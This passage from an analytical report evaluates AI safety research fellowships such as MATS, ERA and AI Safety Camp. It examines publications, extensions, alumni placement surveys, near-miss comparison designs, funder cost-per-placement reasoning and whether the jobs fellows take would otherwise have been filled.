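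These findings can be reconciled. Universities look at publications when they choose professors, so papers should help there even if they are a weak sign of talent. MATS alumni see a similar benefit. In a 2025 survey reported in Part C8 of the unsigned analysis, 30 credited the programme with a stronger résumé and 32 with greater skill. Papers may be less useful for predicting whether someone will stay in research, which is closer to what Brass and colleagues tested.

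These findings are only a rough guide to AI safety. The graduates in the study by Brass and colleagues had published an average of 5.4 papers from PhDs that took years, whereas a fellow may leave with one draft. With so little output, the topic and the mentor probably affect the result even more. A selection committee has reason to take a good first-author paper seriously, but not to dismiss a fellow who doesn't have one.

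### Time to finish

The programmes offer extensions to address the objection that two or three months is too short to produce much research worth judging.

In 2024, MATS reviewed an early version of the extension, which then lasted four months and followed a ten-week main programme. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied. Almost all wanted to continue their research, and they generally felt that they had only just built up momentum and were far from having publishable results. By the end of the extension, about 75% had published a paper, a blog post or code. These percentages are rough because the review relies on surveys with 16 and 18 responses. The review is also unclear about peer-reviewed papers, giving a figure of 57% of those who published in one place and 57% of the whole cohort in another.

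The table above supports the same conclusion. In every cohort with both figures, fellows who took an extension were more likely to have published. The extra months surely helped, but MATS chooses people for extensions partly because their research is going well, so some of them would have published more anyway.

Extensions have since become normal. Pivotal funded extensions for 70% of the fellows who applied from a 2025 cohort, according to a listing by Harvard FAS Career Services, and for about 90% from the following cohort. MATS reports a recent rate of roughly 80% in *Autumn 2026*. With rates this high, getting an extension shows that a project is going reasonably well, but not that it is among the best.

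This suits fellows who want to keep doing research. They also no longer have to finish a paper in the nine or twelve weeks, which could leave more time to explore at the start. But the money is for continuing research. A physics graduate who decides in the last week to try policy may need another few months just as much, to test that decision, and would normally have to look for funding elsewhere.

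## What placement figures and funder evaluations show

By a placement count, a fellowship succeeds if its graduate is working on AI policy two years later, even if their interpretability paper never appeared. The argument for this measure is that a fellowship lasts months while a career can last decades. On this view, papers and what fellows learn about themselves matter mainly because they help capable people start work on AI safety, and sooner is better if dangerous AI systems may be only a few years away. Ryan Kidd similarly describes the main goal of MATS as getting talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible.

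Comparing fellows' jobs can also reveal successes that comparing their papers would miss, since a fellow who joins a government institute may never publish anything but can still be doing what the programme hoped for.

### What alumni report

In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS said about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. MATS had trained 446 fellows by then, but it did not say how many of them the figure covered or what counted as AI safety work.

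Placement figures can change a great deal depending on what counts as a placement and who answers the survey. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment work, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. This included 49% who had a job or internship and 29% who were doing research independently. The share for all alumni would be about 36% if none of the people who didn't reply were doing alignment work, and about 90% if all of them were.

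MATS also asked respondents what difference the programme had made. By coincidence, the share who said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it was also 78%. Combining the two answers makes the result hard to use, because "possibly" is such a weak claim. A tenth said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. One respondent would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but was unsure whether that was a good thing. This person may count as both a placement and a counterfactual effect even if technical research is the wrong job for them.

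When MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, 123 replied. They cited professional connections (24 mentions) and a reference from their mentor (21) less often than the greater skill and stronger résumé noted above. Alumni who are doing well are more likely to answer such a survey, so these counts are weak evidence about fellows in general. The mix is still interesting because skill makes someone better at a job, while a résumé or reference may mainly help them get it ahead of someone else.

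### Fellows who take another fellowship

Public profiles can include people who don't answer surveys. The figure given earlier for ERA fellows who did a second fellowship comes from a dataset that one researcher compiled by hand and described in January 2026. The dataset covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including ERA, MATS and Pivotal. About 80% of them seemed to be working in AI safety, which matches MATS's own figure.

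The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researcher had no formal definition of AI safety work, relied partly on AI tools and personal judgement, and called the result directional. The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who leave the field may remove a fellowship from their profile. The researcher also estimated that about 4.5% of the alumni worked at companies building the most advanced AI models, but not on their safety teams. People who think those companies are creating the danger would be unlikely to count these jobs as successes.

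The records of further fellowships are more reliable. Of the 84 ERA fellows in the dataset, 9.5% had done another fellowship before ERA and 20.2% did one after it. MATS fellows more often did another fellowship before MATS (15.1%) than after it (6.9%). The researcher thought that so many repeat fellowships didn't "feel enormously efficient". Kidd compared them to the several internships an undergraduate might do before settling on a career.

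Kidd's comparison fits ERA fairly well, because ERA seems to take people at an earlier stage than MATS does. Someone who tries research at ERA and then spends a longer period at MATS may be making normal progress. But each repeat fellow takes a place that a newcomer could have had, and the profiles don't include people's reasons for applying again.

Repeat fellowships make it misleading to add up placements across programmes. The researcher found 13 direct moves between ERA and the fellowship at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. If those 13 people all found jobs in the field, both programmes could count them, and a funder that supported both might think it had paid for 26 placements.

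### Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants

Later in 2026, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited what 17 talent programmes, including MATS and ERA but not CBAI or Pivotal, had published about their results. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave the full cost of each outcome. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses and was not among the 17, published its impact assessment in response to the audit and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

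In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, which particularly struck the auditor. People that keen might well have entered the field anyway, in which case a high placement rate partly reflects whom MATS selects. That worry is reasonable, but someone willing to work unpaid can still lack a supervisor.

The auditor proposed the comparison described earlier, between fellows and applicants who scored just below them. The most careful version is called regression discontinuity. Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100. The evaluator chooses an outcome, such as full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the decision, and publishes the plan before looking at any data. Someone who doesn't know which applicants got in then looks up what each one is doing.

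Next, the evaluator plots the share working in AI safety against the application score. One line summarises the applicants a few points below 70, and another summarises those a few points above. Both lines will probably slope upwards, because stronger applicants tend to do better with or without a fellowship. The estimated effect is the gap between the two lines at the cutoff:

effect = expected outcome just above 70 − expected outcome just below 70

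If the estimated chance of working in the field is 50% just below a cutoff score of 70 and 62% just above it, the fellowship raised that chance by 12 percentage points for applicants near the cutoff. Comparing all fellows with all rejected applicants might give 80% and 30%, but much of that difference could come from selection. The estimate at the cutoff is valid only if people just above and just below 70 are otherwise alike, which may not be true if staff adjust the scores of applicants they favour.

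MATS would be harder to study this way because a high enough score only lets people apply to mentors, who turn most of them down. An evaluator would have to divide the jump in employment at the score cutoff by the jump in admissions. If passing the cutoff raised the chance of a place by 10 percentage points and the chance of a job by 1 point, the estimate would be that a place raises the chance of a job by 10 points. But with this many applicants, a one-point jump is almost impossible to tell from random variation.

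Small numbers are a problem even with a clean cutoff. A simple comparison needs about 170 people in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 65% by the usual statistical standards, and regression discontinuity generally needs more. ERA admits 30 to 35 fellows at a time. The auditor suggested pooling applicants from several programmes, which could show whether such fellowships help on average but not which ones help most. The fallback is to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed admission, without fitting regression lines.

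Someone who rates applicants for ML4Good raised a different objection, that its courses exist mainly for the best three participants, who often seem to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that comparing applicants near the admission line leaves them out. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed anyway, so the programme may make more difference to people near the line. This is plausible for getting a job but less convincing for founding an organisation, where meeting the right co-founder could change what someone does for years. The auditor accepted that the method is better for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether a programme should exist.

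Kidd objected that MATS is trying to help people enter the field sooner, and doesn't claim that every alumnus would otherwise never have entered it. The auditor thought this made the comparison easier, because an evaluator can measure the time until someone's first job. Suppose fellows typically start work after 9 months and near-miss applicants after 15. Placement rates at 18 months would show no difference, although the programme had gained six months of work from each fellow.

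Kidd also argued that 6 to 18 months is a long time to wait for results when AI is advancing quickly. But the programmes already have scores for people who applied years ago. With those applicants' consent, or another legal basis for using their data, an evaluator could start immediately, and no mentor would have to accept a different fellow.

### Two attempts to estimate the difference

The US National Cancer Institute has run a fellowship in cancer prevention since 1987. It lasts up to four years, much longer than an AI safety fellowship, and its fellows already have doctorates. *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention* (Faupel-Badger, Nelson and colleagues, 2015) compared 119 alumni with 85 applicants the programme had interviewed but not selected. Among the alumni, 52.1% spent most of their working time on cancer prevention, compared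 with 15.3% of the rejected applicants. After adjustment for other differences, the alumni's odds of doing so were about five times as high (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13). The adjustment for type of employer is questionable because the fellowship may have led people to particular employers.

*Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* (Sherrer, Faupel-Badger and colleagues, 2026) reported a follow-up survey in which 87.9% of alumni did at least some work in cancer prevention, compared with 59.2% of strong applicants who hadn't joined. Judging the programme by its 88% placement rate alone would therefore have greatly exaggerated its effect.

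The 29-point difference is also uncertain. Of the 261 alumni the researchers could reach, 189 replied, but only 52 of 320 applicants did, and some of those applicants had turned the fellowship down. Sherrer and colleagues suspected that applicants with successful careers were more likely to reply, which could make the difference look too small. But the programme had presumably chosen the people it thought would do best in the field, which could make the difference look too large. Neither study used application scores to compare people near the admission cutoff.

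The follow-up also suggests that the fellowship may matter more to people without training in epidemiology. Among them, alumni were much more likely than applicants to spend at least half their time on cancer prevention, while alumni and applicants with the training were about equally likely to do so. The comparison included only 16 applicants with the training, so it is only weak evidence for admitting people from outside a field over those already well prepared for it.

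AI Safety Camp, where teams work on short research projects, was the only programme in the 2026 audit to have commissioned an external assessment and published it in full. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* appeared in January 2024. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, had no comparison group, so they used people's publication histories to judge who had changed direction.

Arb Research traced 101 participants from three past camps. Not counting camp projects, 21 of them later published their first work on AI or AI safety. Eight of those 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields and had plausibly moved into AI safety because of the camp. From this, Arb estimated that 5–10% of participants became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher.

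In a separate survey of the camp's alumni, 17 of 24 respondents (71%) worked on AI safety or had a side project in it. That is roughly nine times the share who plausibly changed direction. The lower figure depends heavily on judgement and leaves out anyone whose new career didn't involve publishing. Arb's directors had also attended the camp, and they and the camp's organisers commented on a draft. Even so, Arb's assessment gives a funder a much better idea of what the money might have changed than the 71% does.

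### What funders have published

Good Ventures, a foundation that funds grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, lists a $350,000 grant for CBAI's summer fellowship. According to the two-sentence description, fellows will work with established researchers "to produce meaningful research outputs" and attend workshops and seminars. The description doesn't mention jobs, but Open Philanthropy classed the grant as capacity building, which suggests that it also cared about what fellows would do later. The description doesn't show how Open Philanthropy weighed research output against fellows' later work.

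Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was more explicit about a 2026 funding round for organisations that help people into careers in areas such as global health, animal welfare and climate. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) says that staff judged career-advice and fellowship programmes in six countries by the number of high-impact career transitions per unit of cost. It adds that applicants monitored their outcomes in widely differing ways, and that staff were considering a project to set clearer standards. In 2025, Open Philanthropy had said almost the same about groups that promote effective charitable giving.

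Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has carried out several highly detailed reviews of MATS's impact but never published them. Other donors therefore can't learn from them. Kidd also suspects that Coefficient Giving's staff can evaluate such programmes better than an independent evaluator, because the work requires detailed knowledge of AI safety research. Kidd may be right about judging whether a fellow's work is important, but it takes much less expertise to find out whether rejected applicants got similar jobs.

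This example uses the $350,000 CBAI grant with invented outcomes. If the grant pays for the whole fellowship and 12 fellows go on to jobs in AI safety, each placement costs about $29,000. If nine of the 12 would have found such jobs anyway, the three extra placements cost about $117,000 each. If the fellows also write six papers, each paper costs about $58,000. The same money pays for both the jobs and the papers, so a funder who values both has to decide how many papers are worth one extra placement.

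Suppose a second fellowship gets the same grant and produces only eight placements, five of which would not have happened without the fellowship. Its cost per placement is higher than the first fellowship's, at about $44,000, but its cost per extra placement is lower, at $70,000. A funder who sees only the number of placements would support the wrong fellowship.

### Would someone else have taken the job?

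Even the three extra placements might not add three people's work to AI safety. If two of those fellows took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, the grant changed three careers but added only one person's work to the field, at a cost of $350,000.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what AI safety organisations need. The interviewees described many talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations therefore looked for people who could work with little supervision, and some large ones couldn't expand because of internal headcount limits. In those conditions, a fellow who gets an ordinary junior job has quite possibly taken a place that a similar candidate would have filled.

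Senior and unusually independent people are different because an organisation that can't spare anyone to supervise may prefer to leave a post empty. A fellowship that makes someone independent could therefore fill a job that would otherwise have stayed open. The interviews don't show how often this happens, because MATS reported impressions rather than counts. Data on how long vacancies last and how many good candidates reach the final round would be more useful.

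Fellowships may also help employers decide whom to hire. The interviewees gave most weight to having worked with a candidate themselves, or to a reference from someone they trusted who had done so. A mentor can supply that reference, and several employers wanted mentors to assess every fellow on a standard list of qualities. Such information can save time and lead to better hires even if the field does not grow, but a placement count does not measure that benefit.

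Employers disagreed about how long they needed to observe a candidate. Some thought three-month projects were often too short to show whether a researcher could work without close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. A fellowship designed around hiring might therefore drop the paper. For governance jobs, interviewees wanted people who understood how government works from the inside, and recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks. Our physics graduate might learn more there than by writing a policy paper alone.

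Past placement rates may also be a poor guide to future ones. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of it, and research judgement to become more valuable. If a programme did well by training people to run experiments quickly, employers may no longer need its future graduates.

Placement rates can also understate a programme's effect, because a founder can create jobs for other people but is counted once, the same as a fellow who takes an existing post. MATS says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. These new organisations may compete with older ones for money and senior staff, so some of the jobs they create may not be a net gain.

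For ordinary hires, the auditor suggested asking the hiring manager who the other finalists were and what the organisation would have done if the fellow hadn't applied. The manager would still be partly guessing, but would have seen the other candidates, which the fellow and the programme usually haven't.
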